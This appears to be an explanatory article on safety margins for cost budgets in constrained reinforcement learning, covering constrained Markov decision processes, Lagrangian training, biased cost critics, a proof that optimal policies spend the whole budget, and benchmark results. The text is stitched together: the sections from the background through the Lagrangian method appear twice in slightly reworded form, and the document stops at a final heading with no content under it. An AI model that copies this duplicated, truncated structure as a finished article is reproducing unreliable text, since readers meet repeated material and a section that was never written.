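# Safety margins on cost budgets in constrained reinforcement learning

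## Background: rewards, costs and a budget

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns behaviour that earns more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which the agent incurs when it does something its designer wants to limit, and a budget that caps the total. Training usually works with an estimate of the cost, and the agent can exceed the budget if that estimate is too low. A safety margin is the part of the budget that the designer holds back to guard against this.

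### Policies, episodes and returns

At each step the agent is in some state (for a robot, say, its position and sensor readings) and takes an action. Its policy assigns a probability to each action available in that state. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the way. The policy and the environment can both be random, so the same policy can give different returns in different episodes. Training therefore aims for a high expected return, which is the average over all possible episodes, weighted by their probability.

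Many formulations also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. Costs are discounted in the same way, so anyone reusing a published cost limit needs to know whether it applies to a discounted total. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which each unsafe step costs 1 by default. Its experiments used episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25 on the undiscounted total cost, which allows one unsafe step in forty. With γ = 0.99, the same rate of unsafe steps gives a discounted total of only about 2.5. A safety margin of 2 would therefore be 8% of the undiscounted budget but about 80% of the discounted one.

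### Why the cost is a separate number

Instead of setting a budget, a designer could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe step. Ray and colleagues argue against this because nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce the wanted level of safety. Too small a penalty leaves the agent unsafe, and too large a penalty may prevent it from learning anything. With a limit, the designer specifies the requirement directly. They add that safety requirements tend to level off: below some amount of cost, further reductions no longer make the system meaningfully safer, and the limit marks that point.

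The costs are often simple. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, a robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard area, touches a pillar or knocks a vase out of place. In some tasks, the cost is the robot's speed.

Someone still has to write the cost function, and a badly written one will produce an unsafe agent that stays within its budget. Ray and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that designers can learn cost functions from human data, as they do rewards, and that a rule such as not striking people should carry over between tasks better than a reward does. That seems fair as far as it goes, but a safety margin doesn't solve this problem. It guards against errors in the total when the cost function is right, and if the function leaves out some kind of harm, holding back more of the budget won't account for it.

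### The constrained problem

The standard formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it by starting from an ordinary Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost, write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π and C(π) for its expected total cost:

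R(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] and C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ]

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t. The problem is then

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The number d is the cost budget, or limit. A policy π is feasible if C(π) ≤ d. The slack of a feasible policy is d − C(π), the unused part of the budget, and the violation of an infeasible policy is C(π) − d.

The constraint applies to the average cost per episode, so a policy can far exceed d in many episodes and still be feasible if the other episodes have low enough costs. Where that is unacceptable, a designer needs a stricter constraint, such as a chance constraint, which requires an episode's cost to stay within the limit with at least a stated probability.

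### A delivery robot with two routes

Take a robot that makes deliveries and has two ways of getting there. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and incurs a cost of 50, and the slow route earns 6 and costs 10. Each trip is one episode, and discounting plays no part. The operator allows an average cost of 25 per trip. Before each trip the robot chooses the fast route with probability p and otherwise takes the slow one, so its policy comes down to a single number, and

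R = 6 + 4p and C = 10 + 40p.

Every fast trip costs twice the budget, so the robot can use the fast route only because slow trips pull the average down.

Constrained problems often call for a policy that chooses at random, like a robot that tosses a coin to pick its route. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, studied how to earn the highest long-run average reward under a limit on long-run average cost, with finitely many states. Call a policy simple if it has one fixed action for each state. They proved that, if some policy meets the limit, the best policy is either simple or equivalent to choosing between two simple policies at every step by "the throw of a biased coin". The robot's choice between two routes is about the smallest case of this. The proof also requires that one particular state stay reachable from all the others.

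### True cost and estimated cost

For the robot, C(π) is a line of arithmetic. Small problems whose probabilities are all known are also manageable, since linear programming solves them exactly. In most applications nobody has those probabilities, and C(π), an average over every episode that could happen, is out of sight. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, whose method steers a policy towards its cost limit, note that the gap between true cost and limit "is not directly observable during training". The algorithm works with an estimate instead, Ĉ(π), which can come from several places:

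- Sampled episodes: the designer runs the policy a number of times and averages the total cost.
- A learned value function, or cost critic: a neural network learns to predict, from the current state, how much cost is still to come.
- A simulator: the episodes take place in a model of the world, where they are cheap and nobody gets hurt.
- A learned cost signal: a second model learns from human judgements how much cost to assign, because no sensor can measure the harm in question.

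The kind of error in these estimates determines what a margin has to cover. One source of error is sampling noise. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to decide whether each trip costs 10 or 50. Its true cost is 30 per trip, but the average over 100 trips will typically miss 30 by about 2, in either direction. More trips shrink this error. Achiam and colleagues also point out that an algorithm often needs the cost of a policy it has not yet run, while its episodes come from the previous one.

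Cost critics are more worrying because they tend to underestimate. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a common type of algorithm that reuses data from earlier policies and found that its critic's estimates were far below the average cost of 100 test episodes. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, made the same comparison with 1,000 episodes for two other algorithms, including that of Achiam and colleagues, and found consistent underestimates across several environments. The test averages are also subject to sampling noise, but that noise would not consistently make the critics' estimates look too low. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, still list biased cost estimates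 among the causes of violations.

In practice, Fan and colleagues combine two of these sources by correcting the critic's prediction at the starting states with the average cost of the latest batch of episodes. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic, since the two parts of the correction average over different states. Their convergence proofs assume the exact gap. This kind of mismatch between proof and implementation is common in this literature and worth checking for before relying on a guarantee.

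A designer with a simulator can shrink the sampling error by running it more, but the result is still the cost in the simulator. Ray and colleagues expect that for many problems simulators will be missing or not accurate enough. Learned cost signals have a similar weakness. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), a method for training language models on human feedback, a cost model scores each response, and a moving average of those scores is used as the estimate of the policy's expected cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains that the cost model is trained on people's labels of which responses are more harmful. If the model scores some kind of response wrongly, averaging over more responses will not reveal the error. Without asking people again, it is not obvious what the true cost is.

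Whatever the source, the quantity that matters for a margin is the cost underestimate, C(π) − Ĉ(π), when this is positive.

### The Lagrangian method

The usual way to train under a budget is to combine the reward and the constraint in one objective. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, write it as R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where the weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current weight and updating the weight to λ + α(Ĉ(π) − d), or to zero if that would be negative, where α is a small step size and Ĉ(π) is the estimated cost. If α is 0.01 and the budget d is 25, an estimated cost of 30 raises the weight by 0.05, so the next round penalizes cost more heavily, and an estimated cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05. If training settles with a positive weight,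 the estimated cost equals the budget. This is the normal outcome, because the best policy usually uses the whole budget.

This loop depends on the cost estimate, and Wu and colleagues explain why errors in it do more damage than errors in the reward estimate. A reward estimate can be badly off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, but a cost estimate must be accurate enough to compare with a fixed budget. If the robot's true cost is 27 and its estimate is 24, the weight falls when it should rise, and the next policy will be riskier still.

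Zhang and colleagues raise a separate problem. The weight adds up past overspending, so it reacts late, and noisy estimates make the cost swing above and below the limit during training. They use a technique from control engineering that estimates disturbances and cancels them, which cut violations by up to 74% on a standard benchmark. This smoother control is useful, but I don't expect it to remove the need for a margin, because a controller can't correct a constant error in the signal it uses.

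## Background: rewards, costs and a budget

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns behaviour that earns more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which the agent incurs when it does something its designer wants to limit, and a budget that caps the total cost. Training usually works with an estimate of the cost, so the agent can exceed the budget if the estimate is too low. A safety margin is the part of the budget that the designer holds back to guard against this.

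### Policies, episodes and returns

At each step the agent is in some state (for a robot, say, its position and sensor readings) and takes an action. Its policy assigns a probability to each action available in each state. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Both the policy and the surroundings can be random, so the same policy can give a different return each time. Training therefore aims at the expected return, which is the average return over all possible episodes, weighted by their probability.

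Many formulations also multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of its value. Costs are discounted the same way, which matters when reusing a cost limit from a published experiment. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which each unsafe step costs 1 by default. Its experiments used episodes of 1,000 steps and an undiscounted cost limit of 25, which allows one unsafe step in forty. With γ = 0.99, the same rate of unsafe steps gives a discounted total of only about 2.5. A safety margin of 2 would therefore take up 8% of the undiscounted budget but about 80% of the discounted one.

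### Why the cost is a separate number

Ray and colleagues argue for limiting the cost instead of subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe step, because nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce the wanted level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent remains unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. With a limit, the designer specifies the requirement directly. Ray and colleagues add that reducing the cost below some point tends not to make the system meaningfully safer, and the limit marks that point.

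The costs are often simple. In Safety-Gymnasium (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, a robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard area, touches a pillar or knocks a vase out of place. In some tasks, the cost is the robot's speed.

Somebody still has to write the cost function, and a badly written one can produce an unsafe agent that stays within its budget. Ray and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They reply that designers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn rewards, and that a rule such as not striking people should carry over from one task to another better than a reward does. That seems fair, but a safety margin doesn't help with this problem. A margin guards against errors in the total cost when the cost function is right. If the cost function leaves out some kind of harm, holding back more of the budget won't add it.

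### The constrained problem

The standard formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it by starting from an ordinary Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost, write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π and C(π) for its expected total cost:

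R(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] and C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ]

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t. The problem is then to

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The number d is the cost budget, or limit. A policy π is feasible if its cost C(π) is at most d. The slack of a feasible policy is d − C(π), the unused part of the budget, and the violation of an infeasible policy is C(π) − d.

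The constraint limits the average cost over episodes, so a policy can far exceed d in many episodes and still be feasible if its cost in the others is low enough. Where that is unacceptable, a designer needs a stricter constraint, such as a chance constraint, which requires the cost of an episode to stay within the limit with at least a stated probability.

### A delivery robot with two routes

Take a robot that makes deliveries and has two ways of getting there. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and incurs a cost of 50, and the slow route earns 6 and costs 10. Each trip is one episode, and discounting plays no part. The operator allows an average cost of 25 per trip. Before each trip the robot chooses the fast route with probability p and otherwise takes the slow one, so its policy comes down to a single number, and

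R = 6 + 4p and C = 10 + 40p.

Every fast trip costs twice the budget, so the robot can use the fast route only because slow trips pull the average down.

Constrained problems often call for a policy that chooses at random, such as a robot tossing a coin to pick its route. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, studied how to earn the highest long-run average reward under a limit on long-run average cost, with finitely many states. A policy is simple here if it has one fixed action for each state. They proved that if some policy meets the limit, and one particular state stays within reach from all the others, the best policy is either simple or equivalent to choosing between two simple policies at every step by "the throw of a biased coin". The robot's choice between two routes is about the smallest case of this.

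### True cost and estimated cost

For the robot, C(π) is a line of arithmetic. Small problems with known probabilities are also manageable, since linear programming solves them exactly. In most applications nobody has those probabilities, and C(π), an average over every episode that could happen, is out of sight. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, whose method steers a policy towards its cost limit, note that the gap between true cost and limit "is not directly observable during training". The algorithm works with an estimate instead, Ĉ(π), which can come from several places:

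- Sampled episodes: the designer runs the policy a number of times and averages the total cost.
- A learned value function, or cost critic: a neural network learns to predict, from the current state, how much cost is still to come.
- A simulator: the episodes take place in a model of the world, where they are cheap and accidents do no damage.
- A learned cost signal: a second model learns from human judgements how much cost to assign, because no sensor can measure the harm in question.

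These estimates can be wrong in different ways, and a margin has to account for the kind of error involved. One source of error is sampling noise. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin, so that each trip costs either 10 or 50 and the true cost is 30 per trip. The average over 100 trips will typically miss 30 by about 2, in either direction, and more trips shrink the error. Achiam and colleagues also point out that an algorithm often has to use episodes from the previous policy to estimate the cost of one it has not yet run.

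Cost critics are more worrying because they tend to underestimate. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained a common type of algorithm that reuses data from earlier policies, and found that its critic's estimates were far below the average cost of 100 test episodes. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison with 1,000 episodes for two other algorithms, including that of Achiam and colleagues, and found consistent underestimates across several environments. The "true" cost in such tests is itself a sample average, but sampling noise would not consistently produce errors in the same direction. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li and Kooij (2026) still list biased cost estimates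 among the causes of violations.

Fan and colleagues combine two of these sources in practice, correcting the critic's prediction at the starting states with the average cost of the latest batch of episodes. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic, since the averages are taken over different states, and their convergence proofs assume the exact gap. Anyone relying on such a guarantee should check whether it covers the exact gap or the estimate.

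With a simulator, the designer can keep reducing the sampling error by collecting more samples, but the result is still an estimate of the cost in the simulator. Ray and colleagues expect that for many problems simulators will be missing or not faithful enough. Learned cost signals have a similar weakness. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), a method for training language models on human feedback, a cost model scores each response, and a moving average of those scores serves as an estimate of the policy's expected cost. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the cost model learns from people's preferences about harmfulness. If it misjudges some kind of response, averaging over more responses will not reveal the mistake. It is also not obvious what the true cost is without asking those people again.

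Whatever the source, the quantity that matters for a margin is the cost underestimate, C(π) − Ĉ(π), when this is positive.

### The Lagrangian method

The usual way to train under a budget is to fold the constraint into the reward. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, write the combined objective as R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where the weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current weight and changing the weight to λ + α(Ĉ(π) − d), or to zero if that would be negative. Here Ĉ(π) is the estimated cost and α is a small step size. If α is 0.01 and the budget is 25, an estimated cost of 30 raises the weight by 0.05, which penalizes cost more heavily in the next round, and an estimated cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05. If the process settles with a positive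 weight, the estimated cost equals the limit. This is the normal outcome because the best policy usually uses the whole budget.

Wu and colleagues explain why this loop is more sensitive to errors in the cost estimate than to errors in the reward estimate. A reward estimate can be far off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, but the algorithm has to compare the cost estimate with the fixed budget. If the robot's true cost is 27 and the estimate is 24, the weight falls when it should rise, and the next policy will tend to be even riskier.

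Zhang and colleagues raise a separate problem. The weight adds up past overspending, so it reacts late, and noisy estimates make the cost swing above and below the limit during training. They borrow a technique from control engineering that estimates disturbances and cancels them, and it cut violations by up to 74% on a standard benchmark. Smoother control helps, but it probably does not remove the need for a margin, since a controller cannot correct a steady error in the signal it uses.

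### The margin

A safety margin m is an amount that the designer subtracts from the limit d before optimising. The algorithm uses the tightened limit, d − m, and needs no other change. With m = 3, the robot trains against a limit of 22, while the operator still judges it against 25. If training brings the estimated cost to exactly d − m, the true cost is d − m plus the underestimate, so the policy stays within the original limit as long as the underestimate is no larger than m. Adding m to the estimated cost instead of tightening the limit is equivalent.

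The margin is the part of the cost budget that the designer sets aside, and the slack is the part that the policy actually leaves unused. If the margin is 3 and the policy's cost is underestimated by 2, the slack is 1.

Process engineers used safety margins, which they call back-off, long before reinforcement learning did. Chemical plants tend to be most profitable right at their operating limits, where a small disturbance can cause a violation, and *Economic impact of disturbances and uncertain parameters in chemical processes* (1996) gives this as the reason for moving the operating point inside the limits. *Integrating process design and control using reinforcement learning* (2021) credits Narraway and colleagues with one of the earliest structured procedures: find the best steady operating point, make a linear approximation of the plant around it, then move the point away from the limits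 until the plant stays within them under disturbances. Back-off reduces profit, and *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes* (2014) aims to choose it so that as little profit as possible is lost.

Control theorists use the same technique in model predictive control, where a controller re-plans at every step with a model of the plant. They tighten the constraints in the model so that the real plant meets the true ones. Some versions compute a "tube" around the planned path that contains every possible deviation. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) brought these margins, called back-offs, into reinforcement learning for chemical processes. Its aim is stricter than keeping an average within budget. A constraint that holds in expectation may still be violated very often, so the method tightens the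 limits until the process satisfies them with a chosen probability. It searches for the smallest back-offs that achieve this, because larger ones reduce performance.

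## Check whether the budget will be used up

A designer needs a margin only for errors larger than the gap between the policy's estimated cost and the limit. If the delivery robot finishes training with an estimated cost of 15 against its limit of 25, the estimate can be 10 too low before the robot breaks the limit. If it finishes at 25, any underestimate means the robot exceeds the limit by that amount. So it is worth finding out early how much of the budget the trained policy will use. Under most limits that people set, it will use the whole budget, and there is a proof of this for small problems.

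### Why the best policy spends everything

Fan and colleagues prove this for problems with finitely many states and actions and discounted totals. Their theorem covers all stationary policies, meaning policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. If some policy meets the limit d, and every policy that would be best if cost did not matter exceeds it, then every best policy within the limit has a cost of exactly d.

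The proof works with occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1, so ρ is a table of shares. If braking at the loading dock takes up 3% of the agent's discounted time, that cell holds 0.03. Reward and cost are then weighted sums over the table:

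R(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ) and C(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Averaging two tables therefore averages their rewards and their costs. The proof also needs the averaged table to belong to some policy, and it always does. Dividing each entry by the total for its state gives that policy. Suppose policy A turns into a warehouse at a junction and policy B always drives past. All the warehouse entries in the averaged table come from A, so the resulting policy enters the warehouse half the time and behaves like A inside. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities state by state gives a different policy, which also enters half the time but, once inside, mixes A's action probabilities with B's, even though B never goes there.

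Now suppose that π*, a best policy within the limit, had slack, so that C(π*) < d. Let π₀ be a policy that is best when cost does not matter. By assumption C(π₀) > d. Its reward must also be strictly higher than that of π*, because otherwise π* would itself be an unconstrained optimum that meets the limit, and the theorem assumes there is none. Mix the two occupancy measures, with weight w on π₀ and 1 − w on π*. The resulting policy has

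reward (1 − w) R(π*) + w R(π₀), which is above R(π*) for every w > 0, and

cost (1 − w) C(π*) + w C(π₀), which is at most d as long as w ≤ (d − C(π*)) / (C(π₀) − C(π*)).

The upper bound on w is positive, so there is room for a small w. That gives a policy within the limit that earns more than π*, which contradicts the choice of π* as the best. Hence C(π*) = d. (The main text of the paper prints a cost symbol where the reward line needs a reward; the appendix has it right.)

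The same argument can be used to find the robot's best policy. Always taking the slow route leaves slack of 15, and always taking the fast route is best when cost does not matter. The largest probability p of taking the fast route that the limit allows is (25 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.375, or three trips out of eight. The cost is then 10 + 40 × 0.375 = 25 and the reward is 6 + 4 × 0.375 = 7.5. The robot cannot do better, because a larger p would raise the reward but push the cost over the limit.

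The second condition requires every unconstrained optimum to break the limit, not just one. Suppose the robot also has a third route that earns 10 and costs 20. Always taking the fast route is still an unconstrained optimum that breaks the limit, but always taking the third route is now an unconstrained optimum too, and it leaves slack of 5. The theorem therefore no longer applies, and the robot can earn the maximum without using the whole budget.

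### What the multiplier reveals about slack

At the optimum, the Lagrange multiplier λ times the slack in the budget equals zero, a condition called complementary slackness. Training code that uses the Lagrangian method keeps a running value of λ, but the condition applies to the value at the optimum.

To derive it, write V for the best reward within the limit, and define

g(λ) = the maximum over all policies of R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

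For a policy within the limit, C(π) − d is zero or negative, so subtracting λ times it can only help. That makes g(λ) at least V for every λ ≥ 0. In a finite problem the whole task is a linear program over occupancy measures, and linear programming duality guarantees some multiplier λ* ≥ 0 for which g(λ*) = V exactly. Put the best feasible policy π* into the definition of g:

V = g(λ*) ≥ R(π*) − λ*(C(π*) − d) = V + λ*(d − C(π*)) ≥ V

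The two ends are equal, so everything in between is equal as well, and λ*(d − C(π*)) = 0.

The multiplier and the slack therefore can't both be positive, but they can both be zero, so zero slack doesn't show that the multiplier is positive. If the robot's limit were exactly 50, always taking the fast route would use the whole budget. A looser limit would not increase the robot's reward, so the constraint isn't binding by the usual definition, and zero is a valid multiplier (as is any value up to 0.1). Yet if the true cost of the fast route is 52, the robot exceeds its limit by 2. A multiplier of zero is therefore poor evidence that a policy has slack, and the designer should measure the slack directly.

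At the robot's actual limit of 25, the multiplier is 0.1, which is the reward gained per extra unit of budget. With that weight, the penalised reward R − 0.1C equals 5 for every value of p, so the budget is needed to single out p = 0.375. A fixed penalty slightly below 0.1 makes the robot take the fast route every time, and one slightly above 0.1 makes it always go slowly. Achiam and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated task called Ant-Circle, where a four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle and incurs cost for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a fixed penalty of 1 the agent incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. The arithmetic above probably explains only part of this result, since learning can also fail for other reasons.

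Complementary slackness holds at the optimum but not necessarily during training, so it can be used to check convergence. In the same experiments, Achiam and colleagues tried starting the multiplier at 1,000 in their two simplest environments. The agents respected the limit but earned substantially less reward. If a training log shows a large multiplier and a lot of unused budget, the run has not converged, and the slack may disappear with more training.

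### When some of the budget is left over

The simplest exception is a loose limit. With a limit of 60, the robot takes the fast route every time, at a cost of 50, and leaves 10 unused. The limit doesn't affect the robot's choice of route, and neither does a margin of up to 10.

Some published benchmarks have loose limits. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents eight simulated robot tasks at three difficulty levels, and its experiments include an agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. The PPO agent stayed within the cost limit of 25 in two of the eight tasks at the easiest level, one at the middle level and none at the hardest. Those two tasks at the easiest level require a humanoid to walk under a low ceiling and a two-legged walker to step around hazards on its path. The paper also tracked violations during training for four constrained methods,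 and none of them ever exceeded the limit in either task.

A policy that cannot randomise may also leave part of the budget unused. If the robot must commit to one route, its only possible costs are 10 and 50. With a limit of 25 it has to take the slow route, which earns 6 and leaves 15 unused. The proof fails here because it relies on a mixture that the robot cannot use. This matters less in larger problems, because the robot can vary its behaviour by state instead of at random. If it delivered equally often to eight districts, it could take the fast route to three and the slow route to five, for an average cost of exactly 25.

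Some designers train a randomised policy and then deploy it without the randomness, so that it always takes the likelier action. At p = 0.375, the robot would then always go slowly, and its cost would fall from 25 to 10. With a limit of 35, however, the trained value is p = 0.625, and the deployed robot would always take the fast route, at a cost of 50. Designers should therefore measure the slack on the policy they will deploy.

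With neural networks, the mixing step can fail because the average of two networks' occupancy measures need not correspond to any setting of the network's weights. Fan and colleagues show that a weaker form of the theorem still holds: if the network can represent a policy as good as the best one overall, then every global optimum uses the full budget. But training may stop at a local optimum that is under budget, where no small change to the weights raises the reward, even though a large change would.

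They also work out when slack is worth something locally. A small change can turn unused budget into reward if the direction that raises cost also raises reward. To first order, spending a fraction β of the slack then gains

β × slack × ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖²,

where g_r and g_c are the gradients of reward and cost with respect to the policy's parameters, and ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ is their inner product, which is positive when the two point in broadly the same direction. For the robot the only parameter is p, with gradients 4 and 40. If it starts from always going slowly and spends half its slack of 15, it gains 0.5 × 15 × 160 / 1,600 = 0.75. The formula is exact here because everything is linear. If the inner product is zero or negative, spending more of the budget in this way gains nothing, and an agent can sit inside the limit indefinitely.

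Some algorithms can leave much of their cost budget unused. On a Safety-Gymnasium navigation task, Fan and colleagues compared their boundary-seeking algorithm with CRPO and ESPO, which both settled well inside the limit and earned less reward. They do not generalise from this single task. Tomilin and colleagues found a larger gap between two Lagrangian methods. PPO-Lagrangian used most of its budget of 25 when steering a point robot to goals and when running a four-legged robot under a speed limit. SAC-Lagrangian, which learns from a store of past experience, finished with costs of 5.4 and 0.4 on the same two tasks and earned less reward on both.

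A trained policy with a cost of 5.4 against a budget of 25 may need no margin. But the slack exists because the optimiser failed to find a better policy, so it could vanish with longer training, new settings or a different algorithm. At the hardest difficulty level, Tomilin and colleagues found that walkers trained under the limit from the start were too cautious and left budget unused, while walkers trained first without the limit and then under it made better use of the budget. The designer therefore has to measure the slack again after every retraining.

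If costs are never negative, a limit of zero (d = 0) leaves no room for a margin. The agent can meet it only by never incurring any cost, so every feasible policy meets it with equality, and a tighter limit such as −1 is impossible to satisfy. The robot cannot meet even a limit of zero, since its slow route costs 10. The usual multiplier update also stops working properly, because the multiplier can rise but never fall.

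Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of zero and got low costs but almost no reward. They explain that the multiplier quickly grew so large that it outweighed the reward. Their method learns to predict the probability that the agent will reach a violation from each state, and lets the agent pursue reward only to the extent that it can stay safe. Where even one violation is unacceptable, this method is a better starting point than an average budget with a margin.

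### What trained agents do

Achiam and colleagues tested their algorithm, CPO, on the circle task and on a task of collecting apples while avoiding bombs. They also trained agents with TRPO, which ignores cost, to confirm that the best unconstrained behaviour broke the limit. The theorem's main condition therefore plausibly held. In the two tasks with the simplest robot, a point mass, CPO's cost settled almost exactly on the limit, as the theorem predicts. The apple task gives clearer evidence because its plotted curve shows the actual cost. In the circle task, the algorithm constrained a padded version of the cost and the curve shows that version, so the true cost would have been somewhat lower.

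Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, give final costs for four algorithms on eight tasks, with ten random seeds each. In six of the tasks a robot has to move under a speed limit, which they set at half the speed that an unconstrained PPO agent reached after a million samples. Limits set like that are almost bound to bind. The other two tasks are circle tasks with a limit of 50. Expressed as a percentage of the limit, the final costs were:

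| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 96 | 105 | 97 | 100 |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 109 | 99 | 100 |
| Hopper | 98 | 106 | 97 | 99 |
| Humanoid | 94 | 95 | 79 | 93 |
| Swimmer | 101 | 117 | 97 | 103 |
| Walker2d | 100 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Ant-Circle | 101 | 101 | 100 | 100 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 101 | 99 | 96 | 100 |

The paper introduces the FOCOPS algorithm. Of the 32 results, 26 are within 5% of the limit, and ten are above it. The humanoid under a speed limit was the only task where most of the algorithms left a noticeable part of the budget unused. The four algorithms work in quite different ways, so the problem itself seems to push the cost to the limit, whatever the update rule.

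Ganai and colleagues report the same for PPO-Lagrangian in two Safety Gym tasks. In one, a car drives to a goal past hazards and fragile objects. In the other, a point robot presses the right buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. They write that the algorithm "always converges to the cost threshold" in both tasks.

They also have a counterexample. In their HalfCheetah task, a two-legged runner earns reward for the distance it covers in either direction and incurs cost if it strays too far backwards. PPO-Lagrangian kept the cost well below the threshold, which they call interesting but don't explain. This is probably because an agent that runs forwards can earn reward without incurring any cost. If it can run about as fast forwards as backwards, then an unconstrained optimum, or something close to one, is feasible, as with the robot's third route. The unconstrained agent ran backwards and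 incurred high costs, but apparently only because running backwards was easier to learn.

### A test to run first

The theorem suggests a simple test, which is to train the agent with the cost switched off, measure the average cost of the resulting policy, and compare it with d. The robot's unconstrained policy has an average cost of 50 and the limit is 25, so the designer should expect the constrained robot to use its whole budget.

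A cost critic may underestimate a policy's cost, so it is safer to measure the cost by running the policy on fresh episodes, using the same discounting as the limit. It also helps to repeat the training with several random seeds. Tomilin and colleagues trained 20 seeds per method and found that the 95% confidence interval on final results extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. In two tasks, three seeds happened to give similar results, which made the interval misleadingly narrow.

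Unconstrained training produces the behaviour the limit is meant to prevent, so it should be done in a simulator. If there isn't one, you can train under the real limit and then under a slightly lower one. If the measured cost falls with the limit, the limit binds. For the robot, lowering the limit from 25 to 20 lowers the cost to 20, but lowering it from 60 to 55 leaves the cost at 50. When Tomilin and colleagues tried limits of 15, 25 and 35, PPO-Lagrangian's cost changed with the limit.

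The test can be wrong in both directions, because the theorem is about the best unconstrained policy and training only finds a good one. Tomilin and colleagues trained both PPO and SAC without a constraint in the low-ceiling task. PPO stayed within the limit, but SAC exceeded it by finding behaviour with higher reward and higher cost that PPO had missed. If the unconstrained cost is below d, it is therefore worth trying a stronger algorithm or a longer run before relying on the difference as slack.

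The opposite error occurs in HalfCheetah, where the unconstrained agent broke the limit but a safe policy could probably earn about as much. Repeating the unconstrained run with a very small fixed penalty on cost can catch this error. If the cost drops below d and the reward hardly changes, the constrained policy may well leave slack. If the cost stays above d, the limit binds. This second result is conclusive in a finite problem solved exactly, because when every optimal policy under a penalty λ > 0 has a cost above d, the multiplier λ* must be larger than λ, and complementary slackness then rules out any slack. With a penalty of 0.05, the robot still takes the fast route every time.

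When the measured cost is close to d, or the runs disagree, it is safer to assume that the policy will use the whole budget. If that assumption is wrong, the designer keeps an unnecessary margin, but if the designer counts on slack that isn't there, the policy exceeds its limit.

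## Estimate how far an error will push the policy over the limit

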